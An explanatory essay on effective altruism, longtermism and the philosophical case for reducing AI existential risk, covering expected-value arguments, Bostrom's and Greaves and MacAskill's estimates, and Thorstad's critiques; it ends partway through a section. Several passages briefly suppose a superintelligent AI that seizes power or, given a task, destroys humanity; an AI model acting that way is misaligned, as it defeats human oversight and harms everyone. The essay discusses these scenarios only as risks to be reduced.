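# Effective altruism, longtermism and AI existential risk: the case for risk reduction, alignment work and a global slowdown

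## What are effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and act on them. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The two developed side by side, largely around Oxford University and the San Francisco Bay Area. Many effective altruists and longtermists now think that artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and that reducing this risk is among the most valuable things anyone can do. Some research how to make AI systems safe, some fund that research, and some want governments to slow or pause AI development.

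### Effective altruism

Most leaders of the effective altruism movement endorse a definition by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) divides effective altruism into an intellectual project, working out how to "maximize the good with a given unit of resources", and a practical one, using the answers to improve the world. As a first approximation, he takes "the good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally.

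MacAskill's definition of effective altruism doesn't specify how much people should give or include any duty to sacrifice. He left that duty out partly because 80 per cent of the leaders who answered a 2015 survey wanted it excluded, and partly because people with very different moral views can more easily join a shared project than accept a shared obligation. For example, someone who thinks charity is entirely optional may still want to know which charity achieves the most.

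The definition is also loose about what counts as evidence. In reply to critics who suppose that effective altruists trust only randomised trials, MacAskill argues that no trial could measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, so such questions require theoretical models and careful argument. Most of the case for working on AI risk relies on these methods, and much of the dispute about it concerns how far they can be trusted.

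*Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, gives five examples of its work: preventing pandemics, supplying basic medicine in poor countries, ending factory farming, improving how institutions make decisions, and AI alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Because these causes are so different, members need a way to choose between them.

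### How the movement compares causes

The usual method weighs three factors. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, devised it, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours turned it into something close to a formula.

- Importance, or scale: how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem.
- Tractability, or solvability: what fraction of the problem a doubling of resources would solve.
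- Neglectedness: how few resources already go to it.

In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the three multiply together to give the quantity a donor or job-seeker actually wants, the good that one extra dollar or worker does:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

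The intermediate terms cancel. The last factor is neglectedness. An extra million dollars doubles the budget of a field that has one million but adds only 0.01% to the budget of a field that has ten billion. This reasoning assumes diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so each doubling of effort solves roughly the same share of a problem, and the second billion buys less than the first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* derives a rule of thumb from this assumption, that a problem ten times bigger, or ten times more neglected, offers ten times the impact if all else is equal. 80,000 Hours concedes that nobody knows exactly how returns diminish.

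Pandemics and terrorism are one example. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the United States spends about $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and about $280 billion on counterterrorism, 35 times as much. Terrorism has killed around 500,000 people in fifty years, while COVID-19 has killed more than 21 million, 42 times as many. If the two problems were equally tractable, an extra dollar spent against pandemics would do nearly 1,500 times (35 × 42) as much good as one spent against terrorism. This estimate is crude because it compares American spending with worldwide deaths, uses past deaths as a guide to future ones, and ignores that terrorism may have killed so few people partly because governments spend so much on stopping it. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the extra dollar would still do far more good against pandemics.

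Tractability is the factor most likely to be misjudged, because scoring it means guessing about the future. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and only a few institutes study how to prevent it, so it scores very well on scale and neglectedness, but many scientists believe it is extremely hard to solve. Scores also depend on how a problem is defined. "Malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because it picks out a promising part of the larger problem, and 80,000 Hours admits that a motivated person could exploit this.

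When success is uncertain, effective altruists usually compare expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. Similarly, a project with a one-in-ten chance of solving a whole problem has the same expected value as one that is certain to solve a tenth of it.

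80,000 Hours judges importance mainly by the effect on future generations. It invites readers with other values to use their own measure, which may lead them to rank problems quite differently.

### Longtermism and existential risk

MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017. Until then, people who worried about the far future had mostly described themselves as interested in reducing existential risk, which was clumsy and, strictly, a different thing. He first used the word for a demanding claim, that the most important determinant of the value of our actions is how they affect the very long-run future. Later he used it for a milder idea that he expected more people to accept, that the long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time" (quoted in Steele, 2022, *Longtermism*). *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines it in essentially the same way. The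 more demanding claim is now called strong longtermism, the view that the long-term future is the main determinant of which options are best in the most important decisions. Calls to think long term about climate or poverty usually concern the coming decades, whereas longtermists have thousands or millions of years in mind.

The term "existential risk" is older than "effective altruism" and "longtermism". Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. If it came to pass, it would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

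The definition covers both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential, though the second is easy to overlook. A terrorist could cause extinction by releasing an engineered virus that spreads silently for months and then kills everyone. An intolerant world government could cause a permanent loss of potential if it took power and had the means to ensure that nobody ever removed it. People would go on living, perhaps for a very long time, but they would be unable to achieve almost everything they might have achieved otherwise. Bostrom excludes a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover.

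Longtermism and concern about existential risk often go together, but neither requires the other. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century can want to prevent it solely for the sake of people alive today. A longtermist may prefer to work on political institutions or moral values, or may agree with the economist Tyler Cowen that faster economic growth would do the most for future generations.

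Moral philosophers disagree about how bad extinction would be. On the impersonal view, future good lives matter, no matter who would live them. Extinction would therefore be bad both because it would kill everyone on Earth and because it would prevent every good life that would have followed, and the second loss could be by far the larger.

On the person-affecting view, the only effects that matter are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Greaves and colleagues summarise this as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives". On this view, the deaths of some eight billion people would still be a calamity, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse, because there would be nobody for whom that absence was bad.

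### From global poverty to AI

The best-known precursor of effective altruism is the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). Singer compared people in rich countries to someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by must wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards away or in Bengal.

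It took decades for anyone to build institutions on this. According to GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former co-workers and set up GiveWell to find out which charities really help people. Two years later Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher inspired by Singer, launched Giving What We Can with MacAskill and Ord's wife, Bernadette Young. It asks members to give at least a tenth of their income to cost-effective charities for the rest of their lives. According to Giving What We Can's *Our history*, 64 people joined within a year and together pledged about $21 million. The name "effective altruism" came about almost by accident, when Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours needed a name for an umbrella organisation. MacAskill recounts that seventeen people took part in choosing it on 3 December 2011 and settled on the Centre for Effective Altruism.

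A separate group had by then been worrying about AI for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up AI development. He soon began to fear that later systems would become superintelligent, far exceeding humans, and would be dangerous. From 2005 the institute concentrated on the risks, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom had similar fears, and his 2002 paper describes a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He tentatively ranked this kind of error fourth among the possible causes of sudden extinction, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

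In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in part to study existential risks, according to LessWrong's *existential risk* page. LessWrong is an online forum. The people who gathered there and around MIRI became known as "rationalists", and they share an interest in reasoning well and correcting their own biases.

Effective altruism and work on existential risk became linked through people, money and argument. Ord and Bostrom worked at the same university, and Ord later joined Bostrom's institute. The money came mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune. According to Open Philanthropy's *About Us*, Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell. GiveWell, which began by rating poverty charities, thus helped to create one of the main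 funders of AI safety. Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in 2017, led by Karnofsky, and by 2020 had announced nearly $10 million in grants to MIRI over two rounds.

The argument extended Singer's. If a child's distance from us in space makes no moral difference, it is hard to see why distance in time should. Once future people count, a danger that could prevent them from existing rates very highly on importance, and it rated very highly on neglectedness because hardly anyone was working on it. The argument was always weaker on tractability, and donors who held a person-affecting view of ethics had less reason to accept it.

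Three books brought these ideas to a wider public. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the case for alignment research and became a New York Times best-seller. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gave rough probabilities for a range of existential risks and argued that humanity should at least spend more on protecting its future than it does on ice cream. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022 with heavy press coverage and, as Steele notes, an endorsement from Elon Musk. Three months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and many newspaper readers first read about longtermism and the scandal within the same six months.

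The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford institutions that did much of the early thinking on these ideas, no longer exist. Philosophers and economists worked on longtermism at the Global Priorities Institute from 2018 until it closed in July 2025.

### Four overlapping groups

Effective altruists, longtermists, rationalists and AI safety researchers share people, funders and reading lists, and outsiders often treat them as one group. The people who endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of effective altruism included Singer, Hassenfeld of GiveWell, Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute and Nate Soares of MIRI.

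Effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers still differ in their commitments. A rationalist need not be altruistic. An AI safety researcher may have come to the subject through computer science and care far more about the next twenty years than the next million. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy mosquito nets is an effective altruist even if they think the talk of superintelligence is overblown.

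Many effective altruists do not put AI first. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, more than 150,000 donors have used GiveWell's research to give over $2 billion, mostly to health programmes, some of which can save a child's life for about $5,500. Only a few thousand researchers worldwide work on alignment, while tens of thousands of people apply effective altruism's ideas in some form. When MacAskill listed the movement's achievements in 2016, he put AI safety third, after bednets for 6.5 million children and 360 million hens spared from cages.

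## Why would preventing human extinction outrank other causes?

Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible. To rank its prevention above fighting malaria or poverty, longtermists have to show that extinction would be far worse than any disaster people could recover from, and that a reasonable amount of money or effort can lower the risk.

### Killing 99% and killing everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit believed that the difference between the second and third outcomes was "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second. He thought most people would say the first difference was bigger, and it does account for nearly all the deaths.

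His reason was how much time may be left. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. The 1% who survived the smaller war, about 80 million people at today's population, could rebuild and civilisation could continue, but the larger war would leave nobody to rebuild it. If the survivors had no hope of rebuilding, the two wars would be almost equally bad, which is why existential risk includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

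Parfit also considered a version of the argument, which he traced to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which science, art and progress towards a just world matter more than happiness. Extinction would end all three, and their highest achievements would probably have come in future centuries.

Parfit was wary of ranking outcomes by the total quantity of whatever makes life worth living, a rule he called the Impersonal Total Principle. It implies his Repugnant Conclusion, that however good the lives of ten billion people are, some vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He found this very hard to accept, and thought anyone who agreed had strong grounds for resisting the principle. Later longtermists have mostly used it in their calculations anyway, because it keeps the arithmetic simple.

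### Bostrom on safety and speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate the size of the future that extinction would destroy. He first calculated how many possible lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each star, each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion possible lives lost. If it ran human minds on star-powered computers instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

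These figures look like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom drew a different conclusion, because humanity might never settle the stars at all, and that would cost far more than arriving late. Suppose a settled supercluster produced the same value, v, every year for L years. A delay of d years would lose v × d. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would gain 0.01 × v × L. The gain equals the loss when

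d = 0.01 × L

Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if L is only one billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. The number of people around each star makes no difference, because v cancels out. The result depends on the future lasting billions of years, while the delays people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He did not extend this to people with a person-affecting view, who must also weigh the chance that those alive today will die of old age before the technology arrives. Delaying the technology is worthwhile only if the delay makes the future safer.

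A decade later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) made the case without relying on space travel or digital minds. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, is then worth a hundred million lives (10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁸).

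Bostrom then allowed a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives, most of them digital. On that assumption, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give 10³⁰. Correcting the figure by a factor of ten billion does not affect his conclusion or change anyone's mind, so it is not much use as a measurement.

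Bostrom turned the argument into a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He did not offer it as an absolute principle, because people have other moral aims. A donor also can't use it to work out how much a particular project would reduce the risk, or how much that would cost.

### Greaves and MacAskill on strong longtermism

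In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. These decisions include how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should take up. Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as starting about a century from now, and they judge options by the results people can reasonably expect when they choose.

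To make their case, they need an option whose expected benefits in the far future greatly exceed the most good that money can do in the near future. They base the near-term figure on insecticide-treated bednets, which they say save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. This leaves out any effects bednets might have on the distant future.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that some actions can have lasting effects, even if the effects of most actions fade, because the world can enter what they call persistent states, conditions that last for an extremely long time once reached. Extinction is the clearest example, since humans are very unlikely to evolve again, and survival is another. If the world could soon settle into either state, and an action today changes the odds, the effect lasts as long as the state does. Rule by a superintelligent AI could also be a persistent state, whether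 the AI seized power for itself or a dictator used it to entrench an ideology.

The value of reducing extinction risk depends on how many people the future holds. If humanity lasts a million years, as many mammal species have, and stays on Earth with ten billion lives a century, the total is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. Spreading through the solar system would raise it to 10²⁷, and through the Milky Way to 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ with digital minds. The largest scenario dominates the expected number of lives, even if it is unlikely. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of spreading through the Milky Way, without digital minds, adds 10³² lives to that number.

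Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. Because they do not want to rely on remote chances of space settlement, they repeat each calculation with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴. These are their estimates of the lives that $100 saves, or the equivalent in value:

| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ future lives | If 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
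| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The asteroid estimate has the best evidence. Astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids near the Earth, and put the chance of a ten-kilometre one hitting in the next century at about 1 in 150 million. For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill average published estimates to get a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction this century, and assume that spending $250 billion would reduce that risk by 1%. For AI, they admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" and use their own judgement.

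But if there are just 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety is the only one of the three options that beats bednets. Without space settlement and digital minds, the case therefore depends on the AI safety estimate, which has the least evidence behind it.

### One calculation from start to finish

The AI estimate takes four steps, shown here with the smallest of the three population figures.

1. Lives at stake: 10¹⁴. Greaves and MacAskill count an AI catastrophe as at least as bad as extinction.
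2. Change in probability: they assume a 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
3. Expected lives saved: 10¹⁴ × 0.00001 = 10⁹, or a billion.
4. Cost per expected life: $1 billion ÷ 1 billion lives = $1.

At $1 a life against $4,000, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets.

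This answer depends mostly on the number of lives counted, because people can disagree about that number by far more than they can about the other inputs. With 10²⁴ lives, the cost per life saved falls to a ten-billionth of a dollar. If only the eight billion or so people alive today count, the same $1 billion saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, and bednets save more lives per dollar. All three cases assume the same risk and the same effect of the spending.

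For a given number of future lives, the answer depends on how much the money can reduce the risk. With 10¹⁴ lives, AI safety is a better use of money than bednets if $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 400 million. Nobody can measure whether a research programme achieves even a reduction that small, and some work might raise the risk. Greaves and MacAskill also try much less favourable assumptions, in which the risk is 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of it, so saving a life costs $100,000. They consider this combination unreasonable, but accept that the point is contentious.

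Their figures apply to the next dollar spent when AI safety was very neglected. They knew of only one major foundation that prioritized it, which was spending under $30 million a year. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) likewise note that the standard case concerns the present marginal value of reducing a few risks, in a few choices.

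### Reasons that do not depend on adding up lives

Toby Ord thinks the loss of humanity's future is the strongest reason to guard against extinction. In *The Precipice* he also gives reasons that don't depend on multiplying lives by probabilities.

In his argument from the past, Ord points out that everyone alive today has benefited from the hard work and sacrifices of earlier generations. Nobody can benefit the dead in return, so he suggests that each generation should meet its obligation to them by passing on what it received. A generation that let humanity die out would fail in that obligation and destroy every language, poem and tradition it had inherited.

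Ord also applies the language of individual virtue and vice to humanity as a whole. A civilisation that endangers all later generations for its own benefit lacks patience and prudence. If it knows about a danger but keeps putting off dealing with it, it lacks self-discipline. Ord leaves open whether these collective vices matter in themselves or are only useful for diagnosing what is going wrong.

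The argument from cosmic significance is more speculative. Humans may be alone in the universe. If so, they are the only beings who could explore it, and their extinction would be a loss on a cosmic scale. The argument's weight depends partly on whether life exists elsewhere, which nobody knows.

Robert Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, strongly disagreed with Parfit's case for a more impersonal ethics but reached a similar conclusion. He thought people owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, the arts and the hope of a more just society. Bostrom cites Adams to show that someone need not be a utilitarian to care about existential risk.

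None of these reasons has a unit of measurement, so a person can feel a real duty to their ancestors and still not know how to weigh it against the life of a child whom $4,000 could save this year. Ord's and Adams's reasons give more people cause to care about extinction, but ranking its prevention above other causes still requires either the arithmetic or simply judging it more important.

### Which premises can a critic deny?

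The argument from the size of the future has seven premises:

- The good lives that people would live if humanity survived count in favour of its survival.
- The value of those lives adds up, so vastly more good lives are vastly better.
- A life counts the same whenever someone lives it.
- If humanity survives, its expected future is very large and, on the whole, good.
- People can do something now that changes the chance of survival, and they can foresee in which direction.
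- Expected value is the right guide even when the chance of making a difference is tiny.
- With this much at stake, people ought to do roughly what is best, unless it breaks a serious moral rule or demands a great sacrifice.

A critic needs to deny only one, though some denials leave much of the case for AI safety standing.

The American philosopher Sidney Hook objected to the idea that anyone has duties to the unborn. Thomas Moynihan recounts that Hook told Bertrand Russell it sounded as if "millions of souls" were waiting to be born. Preventing extinction also loses most of its calculated value on a person-affecting view. But Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI takeover or an AI-backed dictatorship might leave an enormous population in existence, so preventing either would change how well those lives go. Many person-affecting views count that as a benefit, but the strictest do not,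 because different people would exist in each outcome. A critic could add that the population might consist mostly of AI systems, whose moral status is disputed.

Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion may think that each extra good life adds less value than the last. Bostrom replies that preventing extinction still outranks other causes as long as a significant part of what is good keeps adding up across lives. That reply would not work against a critic who thinks there is a low limit to the total value that extra lives can add.

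Discounting weakens the argument more. Economists use the term "pure time preference" for counting wellbeing less merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, the whole future counts for about as much as one undiscounted century, or roughly ten billion lives. The AI safety work that cost $1 a life would then cost $10,000, and bednets would be more cost-effective. Bostrom thought his conclusion could accommodate some discounting, but Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate defeats theirs. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero. Beard and Kaczmarek defend pure time preference in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, arguing that moral concern should fade with time for reasons that include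 equality and special duties to particular people.

Critics also question the size of the expected future. Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* that a high risk of extinction in every century would make it much smaller, unless the risk soon falls and stays low. If future lives were bad on average, preventing extinction would do harm, though making those lives better would still do good. Other critics say that nobody can foresee effects so far ahead, or that it is fanatical to chase tiny chances of enormous gains. Greaves and MacAskill list both problems among the weakest points in their own case, along with their cost-effectiveness figures. Ordinary risk aversion gives people more reason to avert catastrophes, so it does not support the critics.

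A critic can also accept that preventing extinction does the most good but deny that anyone has a duty to do it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that most moral theories demand more as the stakes rise. In wartime, for example, people may have to give up luxuries or run serious risks. Some philosophers answer that a tiny expected benefit to each of a vast number of people creates no duty, however large the total. Greaves and MacAskill think this reasoning would wrongly imply that Britons had no duty to fight in the Second World War, since one more soldier also brought each other person only a tiny expected benefit. They concede that the soldier was not giving up a chance to save many identified people. But a donor who chooses AI safety over bednets is not quite giving up that chance either, since nobody can know in advance which children the nets would save.

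## Does the argument from an enormous future hold up?

The philosopher David Thorstad, who worked at the Global Priorities Institute, accepts all the ethics behind the argument from the size of the future but thinks its numbers are wrong. He grants that future lives count in full and that expected value is the right guide, then recalculates what a reduction in extinction risk would be worth. Other critics object to basing the conclusion on tiny probabilities, or doubt that anyone can foresee the effects of their actions over thousands of years.

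### If the risk never falls

Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century, and suppose that neither ever changes. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through the next as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

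If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only 4v. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries as they were. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of survival rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

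The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but a shorter future to save. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of human life.

One century of human life is still worth a great deal. If that value, v, is ten billion lives, a 10% cut in this century's risk saves a billion lives in expectation. But a project that lowers the risk by one part in a trillion saves only a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

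More generous versions of the model raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much and so on, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5v. If it grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth about 60v. Without growth, an action that somehow lowered the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth five-ninths of v.

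Growth matters far more when the risk is low. If the risk is 0.2% a century and value grows as the square of time, the same 10% cut is worth almost 50,000v. In these models, a persistently high risk lowers the expected value of preventing extinction, even though people who want others to take extinction seriously usually argue that the risk is high.

### The time of perils

Ord puts existential risk this century at about one in six, but he does not expect it to stay that high. The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and remain there.

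If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century, surviving this century is worth v for the century itself and 999v for the rest, or 1,000v in total. A 10% cut lowers this century's risk from 20% to 18%. That raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, which is worth 0.02 × 1,000v, or 20v. The same cut was worth 0.1v when the risk was 20% in every century.

That two-hundredfold difference depends on how soon the danger passes and how far the risk then falls. This is what cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth on various assumptions:

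| Later risk per century | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% risk of death per day. One will be safe after the weekend and should spend heavily on surviving until then. The other will be safe only after a year, will almost certainly die before then, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

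Sagan and Ord hope that the risk will fall as humanity's wisdom catches up with its power, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support a drop of the size required. One possible reason for a drop is that a united world would take extinction more seriously than separate countries do. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as their governments do. That might make it care twenty times as much, but the hypothesis needs the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

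Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. In his economic growth model, the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that the worst dangers come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others.

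Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only about one in ten thousand per century. An engineered virus or a hostile superintelligence could probably reach Mars. Settlements around distant stars would be much safer, but Thorstad thinks they are many millennia away.

The most important argument here is that aligned AI would itself end the perils. Thorstad mentions it in a footnote and sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper. In *X-risk agnosticism*, Richard Yetter Chappell describes how a superintelligent system that reliably served human interests could find people building weapons of mass destruction far more effectively than any police force, and could also protect people against misaligned systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that such arrangements could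 last, because software can copy its goals without error and check the copies against each other. An institution run by AI therefore need not drift from its purpose as human institutions do.

AI could also be a different kind of danger from nuclear weapons. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with the distinction between a recurring risk and a one-time transition. People face the risk of nuclear war every year for as long as the weapons exist, but humanity may go through the arrival of superintelligence only once. If so, an estimate that applies the risk from AI to every century counts the same danger many times.

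All this is a reason to expect risk to fall, but it would have to fall enormously for the argument to work. If aligned AI halved the risk for good, from 20% to 10% a century, the future would be worth 9v instead of 4v, which is far from astronomical. A system able to suppress every danger would need extraordinary powers of surveillance, and whoever controlled it could impose a permanent tyranny. Someone who doesn't believe superintelligence is coming has no reason to accept the argument. According to Chappell, Thorstad has called the idea that superintelligent AI could radically improve safety "gag-inducingly counterintuitive".

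Chappell's main reply is that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 2v, twenty times as much as in the simple model. If there is only a 1% chance that the risk falls, but it would fall to one in a million, the same cut is worth about 200v.

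In his blog post *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), Thorstad answers that a hypothesis doesn't deserve a 1% probability merely because someone has described it. He invents a rival hypothesis, that a dictator named Carol will torture every living thing for a very long time. It also has enormous stakes, but nobody gives it a 1% probability. The time of perils hypothesis combines several claims: risk is startlingly high now, it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that the combination deserves even a 1 in 100,000 chance. In a comment under the post, Chappell objects that Thorstad is treating his own starting assumptions as the default and leaving everyone else to argue against them.

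Thorstad is right that a scenario needs evidence, but there is more evidence for this one than for Carol. Risk was low for nearly all of human history, so the hypothesis predicts a return to normal, and AI is at least a possible cause of that return. A probability of a few per cent seems defensible for risk falling to around 0.1% a century. A fall to one in a million that lasts for millions of years is much harder to support, and the largest estimates depend on it.

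At a 20% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is about one in five billion. A civilisation that lasted that long would therefore almost have to be a safe one, but this gives no reason to think that such a long future is likely.

### How much do the published estimates change?

Thorstad tests particular calculations in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). The mistakes are confusing the risk over all time with the risk in one century, ignoring other dangers, and assuming that people will fill whatever space they have.

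He begins with Bostrom's claim that cutting extinction risk by one in a hundred million is worth a hundred million lives, because 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years. The claim holds only if the cut is to the total risk over those billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to average less than two in a million. Some longtermists estimate the risk this century at 20%, which is about 100,000 times higher.

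If existential risk is 20% in every century and people lower only this century's risk by one in a hundred million, the expected benefit falls from Bostrom's hundred million lives to about 50, a reduction of six orders of magnitude.

Bostrom's defenders have a good reply, which is that a donation today only has to help humanity reach a time when the risk might fall for other reasons. It doesn't have to make humanity safe for a billion years. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls almost to zero after this century, the same small cut in risk is worth a million lives. Very low risks do occur in nature, since the nautilus and its relatives have survived for around 500 million years.

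Other dangers matter because someone saved from one catastrophe can still die in another. Thorstad's example is a much-cited study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from pandemics by 1%. Under one of the study's three estimates of that risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Greaves and MacAskill assume the same spending and risk reduction in their pandemic estimate.

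If humanity also faces a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises 400-fold, to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme reduces the danger only in this century, not in later ones, the cost rises another fivefold, to between $35,000 and $100,000. Together, the two corrections raise the cost about 2,000-fold. Thorstad compares the result with the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about $100.

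If the total risk is 1% a century, counting the other dangers makes almost no difference to this estimate, but assuming that the programme's effect lasts only one century raises the cost a hundredfold, to between $1,800 and $5,000 for each year of life. Global health programmes are therefore still more cost-effective.

Estimates of the number of future lives fall much further. Here Thorstad recalculates them with a constant risk:

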